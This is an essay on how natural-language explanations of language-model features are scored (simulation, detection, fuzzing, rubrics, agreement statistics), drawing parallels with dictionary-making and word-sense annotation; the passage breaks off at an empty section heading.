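# Judging natural language explanations of model features with methods from word sense annotation

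## What do feature explanations and dictionary senses have in common?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of trained neural networks. It routinely produces feature explanations, which are short descriptions in ordinary language of what some internal part of a language model responds to. An explanation might read "text in Arabic script" or "verbs of returning". Language models now write these explanations for other language models, sometimes millions at a time, and researchers score the results.

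Dictionary makers have done a comparable job for centuries. They read many uses of a word, decide how many meanings those uses fall into, and write a definition for each meaning, or sense. Computational linguists later asked people to mark each word in a text with the dictionary sense it has there, a task called sense annotation. They had to find out whether two people using the same definitions mark the same text alike, and decide what to do when they do not. Anyone who scores feature explanations faces the same problem.

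### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A neuron is one position in this list, and its activation varies from token to token. Early interpretability work tried to describe neurons one at a time, and often failed because a single neuron can respond to a mixture of things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

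One proposed cause is superposition. On this hypothesis a model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons, so that any one neuron takes part in many directions at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to recover the directions. It takes the model's activations at one token, written as a vector x, and rewrites them as a sum:

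x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is that feature's activation at the token, which is never negative. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty drives most activations to zero, so only a few features are active at any token. Engineers call the full list of directions a dictionary, though it contains no definitions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activations from a layer of 512 neurons and obtained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

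Researchers use the word "feature" in different senses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve it for a structure that predicts the presence of some concept and causally affects it. In a broader sense, a feature is anything inside a model whose activation a researcher can measure at each token, including neurons and SAE directions. The broader sense is better suited to studying explanations because it leaves open whether a given feature represents anything describable.

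### How a language model writes an explanation

Training an SAE does not label its features. There are millions of directions, so another language model is usually used to work out what each one responds to. This practice goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, for which researchers used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Most of the explanations scored poorly, but a little over 1,000 neurons received one that accounted for most of their strongest activity.

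Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a version of the procedure for SAE features. They ran a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature they chose 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens, put the active tokens between double angle brackets, and listed the activation strengths after each excerpt. They then gave the excerpts to Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, and asked for a concise description of what the examples had in common. Explaining a million features this way cost about $200 at their prices.

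One real feature in their study was active in excerpts such as "will return to about its", "and a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The resulting explanation opens with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and adds that these often signal a return, a reversal or a shift.

The choice of excerpts affects the explanation a good deal. When Paulo and colleagues showed only the excerpts with the strongest activations, they got concise, specific explanations that missed much of the feature's weaker activity. Drawing excerpts evenly from strong to weak activations sometimes produced explanations too broad to be informative. The text collection also affects how many features fire at all. In one SAE with about 131,000 features, 15% never fired in the 10 million tokens, compared with only 1% on a collection closer to the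 SAE's training data.

Explanations can also come from other evidence. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) distinguishes input-based methods, which start from the text that activates a feature, from output-based ones, which start from the words the feature makes more likely. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) use no excerpts. They insert a feature's direction into a language model and train the model's later layers to put it into words. They also observe that most explanation still relies on watching features from outside. A lexicographer would recognise that common method of reading many excerpts and inferring what unites them.

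### How a lexicographer works

Kilgarriff (2008) reduces modern dictionary work to four steps in *I don't believe in word senses*. The lexicographer first calls up a concordance, which shows every occurrence of a word in a text collection, one per line, with the word aligned down the page. She then divides the lines into clusters, so that the lines in each cluster have much in common with one another and little with the rest. Next, she works out what the lines in each cluster share, moving lines between clusters as necessary. Finally, she writes her conclusions in the tight format of a dictionary definition.

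The lexicographer groups a word's uses before she defines its senses, and she may not be able to say what criteria she used. Kilgarriff calls the third step "a fallible *post hoc* attempt" to make those criteria explicit. His example is "handbag", which occurs 715 times in the British National Corpus. Nearly all the occurrences concern bags that people open, lose, buy or have stolen. A couple of dozen don't fit so easily, such as those in which old ladies wield handbags as weapons or journalists use the word as shorthand for Margaret Thatcher's way with institutions. On Kilgarriff's account, a pattern like these gets its own sense if it is frequent enough and a reader could not easily predict it from the senses already listed. Dictionaries set these two thresholds differently. Lexicographers call the tendency to list more senses splitting and the tendency to list fewer lumping, and Kilgarriff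 concedes that the opposite decision would often have been just as valid.

Definitions then have to work on text that the lexicographer did not have when writing them. The best-known trial used WordNet, an electronic database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms. Each set represents one concept, and most have a short definition. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) counts more than 118,000 word forms in the database and classes about 17% of its words as polysemous, meaning that they have more than one sense. *A Semantic Concordance* (Miller, Leacock and colleagues, 1993) describes how taggers at Princeton were linking each noun, verb, adjective and adverb in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American writing from the early 1960s, to a WordNet sense. The result, SemCor, contains 352 texts, according to Sketch Engine's *SemCor*. Researchers still use it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait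 Hou and Hwa, 2026) tests model features against its 37,176 sentences.

A tagger who reached the noun "horse" in the sentence "The horse and men were saved, but the oxen drowned" saw five listed senses:

1. a frame that carpenters use (a sawhorse)
2. a chess piece (the knight)
3. a piece of gymnastic apparatus
4. heroin
5. the four-legged animal

The tagger chose the fifth sense and moved on to "men". When no listed sense fitted, the tagger left a comment, a lexicographer amended WordNet, and the tagger went back to the word. One gap found this way was "hot-water heater". Miller and colleagues treated the rate of such gaps as an objective test of a lexicon, and WordNet had a suitable entry a little over 96% of the time. That figure measures coverage and doesn't show whether a second tagger would have picked the same entry.

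### The two procedures side by side

| Step | Lexicographer | Feature explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Calls up the uses of one word in a text collection | Gathers excerpts on which one feature is active |
| Mark | Aligns the word in every line | Brackets the active tokens and lists their strengths |
| Group | Sorts the lines into clusters and re-sorts them | No separate step: the explainer model receives all the excerpts together |
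| Describe | Writes a definition for each cluster | Asks for one concise description of the whole set |
| Test | Has taggers apply the senses to new text and repairs the gaps | Has a judge, a person or a language model, apply the explanation to further excerpts, and computes a score |

The third row shows the largest difference in method. A lexicographer decides how many senses a word has before defining any of them. Paulo and colleagues ask the explainer model for a single description first, so if the excerpts fall into two unrelated groups, the model has to mention both, drop one, or find wording loose enough to cover everything. The over-broad explanations from mixed samples seem to be examples of such loose wording, although a feature with one very general meaning would produce similar explanations.

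The first row shows another difference. Every line of a concordance contains the same word, so the lexicographer knows from the start what the lines share and only has to ask how the word's meaning varies. The excerpts for a feature are known to share only an activation above zero. The explainer has to work out what else connects them, even when they have no words in common, as with "circle back" and "forced to retreat".

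Feature explanations and dictionary senses can both be tested against examples and revised. OpenAI reported that scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples to its own explanation, then revised it based on the neuron's activations. Similarly, lexicographers went back to revise WordNet when a word in the Brown Corpus had a sense that WordNet lacked.

### Polysemous words and polysemantic features

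The terms "polysemous" and "polysemantic" are easy to confuse. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reserves "polysemous" for words with several meanings and "polysemantic" for activations inside a model that serve several functions. "Space" is polysemous because it can mean where astronauts walk or a gap between someone's teeth. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is polysemantic, and no word links the things it responds to. A feature that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic, the opposite of polysemantic.

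A feature can respond to a polysemous word without being polysemantic. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers. A researcher who sorts the excerpts by meaning will call the feature polysemantic, but Ait Hou and Hwa point out that it may be responding to the written word itself, whatever the word means in context. In that case the feature responds to one thing, and "the word *bank*" is a better explanation than "finance and rivers".

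### Where the likeness fails

A dictionary sense rests entirely on human judgement, and nobody can remove one from a language to see how speakers respond. By contrast, researchers can record a feature's activations and also change them. Bricken and colleagues did both with a feature they interpreted as representing Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at high levels. When they removed the feature's contribution while the model was running, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed value after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, and the model's continuations supported their interpretation.

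Such evidence leaves less to judgement, but someone still has to decide whether the weak activations, three-quarters of which are on other text, count against the explanation or are noise. Bricken and colleagues also chose features that suited the test. A program can recognise Arabic script from its character codes, but they admit they know of no equally simple check for other features, such as one for text about fantasy games. For most features, then, we have a record of where the feature was active, and a judge has to decide whether the explanation fits those places.

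A feature's effect on output can call for a different explanation from the one its activating excerpts suggest. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, though the text that activates it has no simple description. OpenAI gives the hypothetical case of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might prepare the model for a capital letter or count sentences, and the activating excerpts would be the same either way.

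Features also differ from dictionary senses because a feature need not correspond to a word or be easy to describe. Lexicographers can assume that "horse" has a meaning to define because speakers use the word and understand one another, but researchers can't assume this about a feature. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description, and OpenAI says that some neurons may represent single concepts that people have no words for. An explainer model can produce a fluent sentence even in these cases. A low score may therefore mean that the explanation is bad, that the feature is a mix of unrelated things, or that the feature is coherent but can't be described briefly in English.

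Even a feature with an obvious name may not activate everywhere the name suggests. The Arabic feature was inactive on several instances of "al-", the Arabic definite article, and in exactly those places another feature for Arabic script was active. Barez and colleagues describe a related fault, absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one covers some of its cases. The explanation "Arabic script, except where a neighbouring feature is active" is accurate, but no dictionary would define a word that way.

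For any explanation, it remains to ask whether judges apply it alike and whether it divides the feature's behaviour in the right places. The feature for returning and retreating illustrates both questions. Paulo and colleagues' illustration of this feature also contains the excerpt "game species were driven". A judge who reads "directional movement" literally might accept this excerpt, while another who gives more weight to "return" and "reversal" might not. The explanation's divisions are also uncertain, because retreating soldiers move through space but a return of responsibility involves no physical movement. A description that covers both may capture a single abstract sense of going back, or it may combine two senses. "Directional movement or change" would also include advancing and arriving, and none of the quoted excerpts suggests that the feature responds to those.

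## How are feature explanations scored today, and what do the scores miss?

Researchers usually score an explanation by checking a judge's answers against the feature's recorded activations. The judge is almost always a language model. Four methods are common.

| Method | What the judge sees | What the judge answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The explanation and a text | A predicted activation for every token | Correlation with the recorded activations |
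| Detection | The explanation and a mix of active and inactive excerpts | Yes or no for each excerpt | Balanced accuracy |
| Fuzzing | The explanation and excerpts with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens fit | Balanced accuracy |
| Rubric scoring | The explanation and excerpts on which the feature is active | A grade on a fixed scale | Average grade |

### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 to score its explanations of GPT-2's neurons. GPT-4 received an explanation and a text, and predicted on a scale from 0 to 10 how active the neuron would be at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the recorded activations, taken over all the tokens in the test:

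r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)² )

aₜ is the recorded activation at token t, pₜ is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Suppose a feature's activations on the four words "they circled back again" are 0, 0, 8 and 0. A judge who predicts 0, 0, 4 and 0 scores a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. A judge who predicts 0, 4, 4 and 0, wrongly including "circled", scores 0.58.

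Paulo and colleagues point out that an SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so a judge mostly has to predict whether the feature is active at all. They therefore replaced the predicted strengths with yes/no questions, which are also cheaper. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge costs $588 by detection. Simulation costs $3,600 if the judge predicts all the tokens at once and $18,700 if it predicts them one at a time.

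### Detection

In detection, the judge receives the explanation and a shuffled set of excerpts. The feature was active somewhere in some of them and nowhere in the others. The judge says yes or no to each whole excerpt, and the usual score is balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (share of active excerpts accepted + share of inactive excerpts rejected)

Guessing scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy, whatever the mix of active and inactive excerpts. In a 2024 blog post on an early version of the method, the research group EleutherAI tested each explanation on 50 active excerpts and 20 inactive ones. A judge who said yes to every excerpt would have been right 71% of the time, but with a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

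Paulo and colleagues include a small demonstration in the judge's instructions. It consists of the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position" and five excerpts with their correct answers. The table below adds the answers of two imaginary judges. One accepts any football position, while the other takes "specifically" to mean that only tight ends count.

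| Excerpt (shortened) | Correct answer | Broad reader | Narrow reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" | yes | yes | yes |
| "names of months used in The Lord of the Rings" | no | no | no |
| "LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington" | no | yes | no |
| "is generally not eligible for ads" | no | no | no |
| "Byron Bell at tackle and guard Amini" | yes | yes | no |

The broad reader accepts both active excerpts and rejects two of the three inactive ones, which gives ½ × (2/2 + 2/3) = 0.83. The narrow reader accepts one of the two active excerpts and rejects all three inactive ones, which gives ½ × (1/2 + 3/3) = 0.75. Each makes one mistake, though both readings are reasonable. The instructions are inconsistent here. Their fuzzing demonstration uses the same explanation word for word, but the correct answer there is to accept an excerpt whose marked words are "running backs"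 and the "end" of "Defensive end".

Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts per feature, with the active ones spread evenly from weak to strong activations. The median detection score was about 0.74, compared with 0.51 for random explanations.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens rather than whole excerpts. The judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked by double angle brackets and says whether every marked token fits the explanation. In correct items, the marked tokens are the ones where the feature was active, while in incorrect items a program has marked other tokens.

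An explanation can score well on one task and badly on another. One feature in Paulo and colleagues' study was active on the word "is" in sentences like "this is technically correct syntax". Its explanation began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 in fuzzing, because a marked "is" fits that description. It scored 0.43 in detection, because such verbs appear in many excerpts and the explanation was too vague about which ones matter. Another explanation, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation, where the judge had to work out which parts of each address the feature responded to.

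Across 800 explanations, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores. Paulo and colleagues also had people grade how well 81 explanations fitted particular excerpts. Fuzzing scores matched those grades most closely (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). However, when EleutherAI researchers inspected features by hand, they found that the judge did adequately on correctly marked excerpts but very poorly on wrongly marked ones.

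### Rubric scoring

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a rubric, a short scale with a description of each grade, to check features of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. A second model, Claude 3 Opus, graded excerpts that activate a feature on a scale from 0, where the explanation has nothing to do with the text, to 3, where it "cleanly identifies the activating text". Templeton and colleagues use these grades to measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active.

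Specificity does not show whether the feature is active wherever the concept appears. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word *stop*" could receive top grades on this rubric because every activating excerpt contains the word, even though the feature is inactive on most uses of it.

Rubrics remain in use, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the excerpts that most strongly activate a feature, then writes a description and grades it in the same reply. The reported score averages the grades for 100 features. The researchers checked GPT-4o's annotations against human annotations, but the scoring does not test whether a description predicts anything about text GPT-4o has not already seen.

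### Why random excerpts make an easy test

Inactive excerpts are supposed to catch explanations that are too broad, but randomly chosen ones seldom do. The explanation "the word *stop*" has high recall, meaning it covers most of the text on which EleutherAI's feature is active. Its precision is low, because the feature is inactive on much of the text it covers. But few random excerpts contain "stop", so a judge given this explanation will correctly reject nearly all of them and score well.

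*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examines how easily simulation scoring can miss that an explanation is too broad. OpenAI scored each neuron on ten texts, five with its strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but its explanation reads "years 2000 and 2001", the random texts can reveal the mistake only if one of them contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost always go undetected.

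Huang and colleagues then tested OpenAI's explanations on text chosen to expose errors. They sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covered and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large text collection for phrases that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. One neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

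The new scores had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's, but all 300 explanations came from the top of OpenAI's scale, so there was little variation to correlate with. The error rates are stronger evidence against OpenAI's scores, because they come from explanations that OpenAI's method had rated among the best.

Hard cases can also come from other features. Paulo and colleagues suggest testing an explanation on excerpts that activate another feature with a similar direction, and cite earlier findings that a significant fraction of explanations cannot be used to tell such features apart.

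### Scoring without reading the explanation

Even with suitable text, the way a program assembles the test can give the answers away. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results from 1,001 runs on 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Neuronpedia's active excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the feature activates most strongly on the ninth token, the middle one. That token is nearly always marked in active excerpts but almost never in inactive ones, where a program scatters the marks.

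Chen scored a rule of answering yes whenever the centre token is marked, regardless of the explanation or the excerpt's words. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that judged the same items with the explanations averaged 0.838. Another rule, based only on the number of marks in an excerpt, reached 0.969, because inactive excerpts averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9.

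Neuronpedia stores the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring program's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced them. A wrong guess would affect only where the marks fall in inactive excerpts. If they fell at random there, the centre rule would score 0.880, still above the judges' average, but it would beat the judges on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting rule does not depend on these positions, so its result is more certain.

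Chen found similar giveaways elsewhere. Delphi, the open-source program that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work, always marks the same position in its inactive excerpts. OpenAI's published data list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. However, Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 was not given the order of the texts.

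None of this proves that the judges took the shortcuts. Chen checked how three judges answered the fuzzing items where the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer. There were only 16 such items per judge, but the judges usually answered them correctly. A separate test with one judge and 49 features did not show that the centred excerpts changed the ranking of features. However, the baselines do undermine the absolute level of a score. A balanced accuracy of 0.838 is weaker evidence for an explanation because a rule that doesn't use the explanation can score higher.

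### The most-frequent-sense baseline

Researchers have long guarded against this in word sense disambiguation, the task of having a program choose the sense of each word in a text. They report a system's accuracy beside the accuracy of always choosing each word's most frequent sense. Many words have one sense that is far more common than the rest, so this rule does well without using the context, and for years many systems struggled to beat it. In Kilgarriff's extreme example, "handbag", about two dozen of the 715 uses were odd. Always choosing the ordinary bag would be right about 97% of the time, so a program with 95% accuracy would do worse than that.

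In feature scoring, the nearest equivalent to the most-frequent-sense baseline is always giving the more common answer, which scores only 0.5 under balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy does not protect against cues that correlate with the right answer, as Chen's marks do. A good system may reasonably rely on the most frequent sense, because it reflects how people use a word, whereas a mark on the ninth token is an accident of how a program cut the text.

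A closer counterpart to the most-frequent-sense rule would be to predict that the feature is active in any excerpt that contains the token on which it is most often active. For a feature that responds to one written word, this rule might score as well as a careful explanation. In that case, the explanation's account of the word's meaning would have added nothing to the score.

Chen recommends reporting, beside every score, the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation. A score then counts as evidence about an explanation only if the judge beats that rule, and if shuffling the explanations among features lowers the judge's score to the rule's level or below. Chen also derives a ceiling for rules that use only the marks. Their balanced accuracy is at most ½(1 + D), where D measures how much the distribution of marks differs between active and inactive excerpts, from 0 for identical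 distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Copying the marks of active excerpts onto inactive ones would bring D to 0 and leave these rules at chance, though Chen did not build such a test.

Chen built a test that removes the position cue by cutting ordinary web text at random points, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The task was simulation, so the scores are correlations between predicted and recorded activations and cannot be compared with the fuzzing figures. Over 49 features, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than most judges, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The explanations therefore help a judge predict where a feature is active, but the predictions are still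 far from the recorded activations.

### How much the settings matter

A score may also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. In 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment and changed one setting at a time:

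- the text collection (four, including Wikipedia and computer code)
- the random draw of activating excerpts (five draws)
- the model that wrote the explanation (two)
- the wording of the explanation (three paraphrases)

For comparison, they also tried three SAE architectures, which are designs for the network that finds the features. The judge was always Gemini Flash. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they computed purity, a score based on whether the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly are also the ones the judge labels as matching the explanation.

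The table gives each source's share of the variance in percent, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| Score | Text collection | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

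Researchers often use these scores to argue that one SAE architecture yields more interpretable features than another, yet architecture's share is never more than 15%. Each row adds up to about 100%, so the shares compare only the five sources and leave out differences between the features themselves. These figures come from the study's full table. The study's main text gives a few different ones, such as 59% for the draw in simulation on Pythia, but the overall pattern is the same.

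Individual features' scores varied widely with the text collection van der Ben and colleagues used, but averaging over many features hid this variation. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 for every collection. When they listed the ten best features by simulation, detection or purity, the lists from two draws overlapped about as much as random lists would.

They also calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores due to lasting differences between features. It is close to 1 if features keep their scores from one run to the next. Across draws it was between −0.08 and 0.35, which is poor for every method. Across paraphrases it was at least 0.82 for simulation and detection, so these two methods are fairly insensitive to wording, but fuzzing reached only 0.24 on Pythia and 0.27 on Apertus. Comparing the explanations' wording doesn't reveal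 the instability across draws. For one feature, five draws led to almost identical explanations, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729.

Some of this variation is legitimate, since a feature for programming syntax should behave differently on Wikipedia and on code. Some of it probably comes from small tests. Van der Ben and colleagues scored detection on at most ten active and ten inactive excerpts, so one changed answer could move a score by 0.05. Paulo and colleagues' 200 excerpts should give steadier results. Van der Ben and colleagues also had the simulator predict one number per text, whereas OpenAI's method predicts one for every token. Even so, researchers should score a feature again on newly drawn excerpts before singling it out for one high score, just as a lexicographer would not judge a definition on ten lines of a concordance.

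### Do explanations predict effects?

An explanation might predict perfectly where a feature is active and still be wrong about how the feature affects the model's output. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its method covered only the input text. Huang and colleagues ran an early test of whether explanations describe the effect on output correctly, by changing neurons' activations and observing what the model produced.

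Their test swaps neuron activations between prompts. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", a model answers 2024. The researchers run it again, but replace the activation of a supposed "years" neuron with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to 2001. They designed such tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, and intervened on groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned the relevant concept.

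Neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random, except that explanations for numbers did better. Neurons chosen by how closely their recorded activations followed the concept did much better than either, so the explanations missed information in the activations that was needed to find the right neurons. Part of the problem may be the use of single neurons as the unit, since Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron reliably changed the answer.

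Later work has mostly moved to SAE features and treats effects as a separate question. Templeton and colleagues set two requirements for an interpretation: the concept should be present when the feature is active, and changing the feature should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Paulo and colleagues turned the second requirement into a score. They let a model continue a set of prompts normally and again while intervening on the feature, and then measured how much more likely the explanation seemed to a judge after reading the altered text:

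S = average log p(explanation | altered text) − average log p(explanation | normal text)

They only compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same words whatever the prompt. For this test they used explanations written from the features' effects. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on it, which suggests that some features are hard to interpret from their activating excerpts but have effects that are easy to describe. *From Input to Output* (2026) accordingly gives each feature one explanation for its input and another for its output. Over 100 features, the input explanations scored 91.4% and the output explanations 66.7%. The two tasks differ, so the gap is only a rough sign that effects are harder to describe.

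Causal tests can mislead too. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains that removing a feature may understate its importance, because other features may carry the same information or the model may recover it from other tokens. The alternative is steering, which pushes the model's activations along the feature's direction. But steering can take the model well outside its normal range, so a striking effect may not show what the feature usually does. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) therefore measures how far steering pushes features beyond their natural values. It also cites evidence that the direction that detects made-up people or things can differ from the one that makes a model refuse to answer about them. Null results can also mislead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a steering test that always pushed in the positive direction, so it registered an effect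 of exactly zero for a feature whose match in the SAE pointed the opposite way.

### Judges and meanings

With a suitable baseline and enough excerpts, simulation, detection and fuzzing can show that an explanation helps a particular judge predict where a feature is active. They don't show whether another judge would read the explanation the same way, and the two readers in the football example did not. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's explanations. They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. To address this ambiguity, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace free prose with a structured description language in *Semantic Regexes*. Their descriptions were as accurate as ordinary explanations and more consistent.

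Checks on judges are becoming more common, but they can be hard to interpret. *C²R* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict whether features would be active on unseen excerpts. Its answers matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74, and its scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 with the larger GPT-5's. The match rate means little without knowing how often each answer occurred, because two judges who say no to almost every excerpt will almost always match, even if they understand the explanation differently.

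The scores also don't show how many meanings a feature has. Paulo and colleagues explained one feature twice. Given its strongest activations, the explainer model described a buffer as something that separates or protects. Given the whole range of activations, it wrote a broader explanation that combined "spatial or temporal separation" with colloquial words such as "buff" and "Buffy" (from the television series). The broader explanation scored 0.93 in detection and the narrower one 0.74, so the broader one is clearly the better predictor, but it makes the feature sound like a mixture of unrelated things. If every active excerpt happens to contain a word beginning with "buff", the explanation "words beginning with *buff*" would match the same excerpts and earn the same score, while describing a feature that responds to only one thing.

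## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Researchers can test directly whether judges read an explanation the same way by giving several of them the same excerpts, having them work independently, and comparing their answers. Computational linguists have done this for sense annotation since the 1990s. They summarise the comparison with statistics called agreement coefficients, most of which correct for the agreement expected by chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement, and the choice of estimate can make agreement on the same answers look poor or excellent.

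### Observed agreement

Observed agreement, written Aₒ, is the proportion of items on which two judges give the same answer. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because judges who pick at random among equally likely options will agree half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three.

Chance agreement also rises when one answer is much more common than the others. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) describe a label that applies to 95% of items. Two judges who each assign it at random to 95% of items will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. An observed agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance.

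This problem is acute for features, because most of them are inactive on almost all text. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes a similar task, in which annotators searched more than 19,000 tokens for passages about renaming genes, and only about 200 tokens qualified. Two annotators who each marked 200 tokens, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

### Cohen's kappa

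Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two judges achieved:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the two judges kept their own rates of yes and no but ignored the excerpts. It is the sum, over all options, of the share of items to which the first judge gave that option multiplied by the share to which the second judge gave it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below that level.

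Suppose two judges apply an explanation to 100 excerpts and agree on 90 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Sample | Both yes | Both no | Only A yes | Only B yes | Aₒ | Aₑ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Skewed | 88 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

In the balanced sample each judge says yes to 50 excerpts, so Aₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In the skewed sample each judge says yes to 93, so Aₑ = 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87 and kappa is 0.03/0.13, or about 0.23.

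Artstein and Poesio defend this drop, which some researchers call a paradox. They argue that reliable judges must be able to tell the options apart, and that when nearly every answer is yes, the only evidence of that ability comes from the few excerpts that somebody rejected. In the skewed sample, judge A rejected seven excerpts and judge B rejected two of those seven, a share of 0.29. Artstein and Poesio show that kappa is close to this share when one option is rare.

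The low kappa is also unstable. If the judges had agreed in rejecting three excerpts instead of two, and still disagreed on ten, kappa would have been 0.32. If they had agreed in rejecting only one, it would have been 0.11. In the balanced sample, a change of one excerpt in either direction leaves kappa at 0.80.

### Samples made up of active excerpts

Rubric scoring usually produces skewed samples because the judge sees only excerpts on which the feature is active. To filter explanations, Meng and colleagues gave a language model each explanation with a set of activating excerpts and had it mark whether each excerpt matched. If the explanation is good, nearly every answer should be yes. Two careful judges could then have a kappa near zero, and if both said yes to everything, kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined. A low kappa on such a sample is therefore weak evidence against an explanation,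 and high observed agreement is weak evidence that the judges understand it the same way.

The better remedy is to change the sample. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on up to 50 active excerpts, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 more inactive ones from places where a feature with a similar direction is active. This gives judges real opportunities to say no, especially on the harder excerpts.

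### More than two judges

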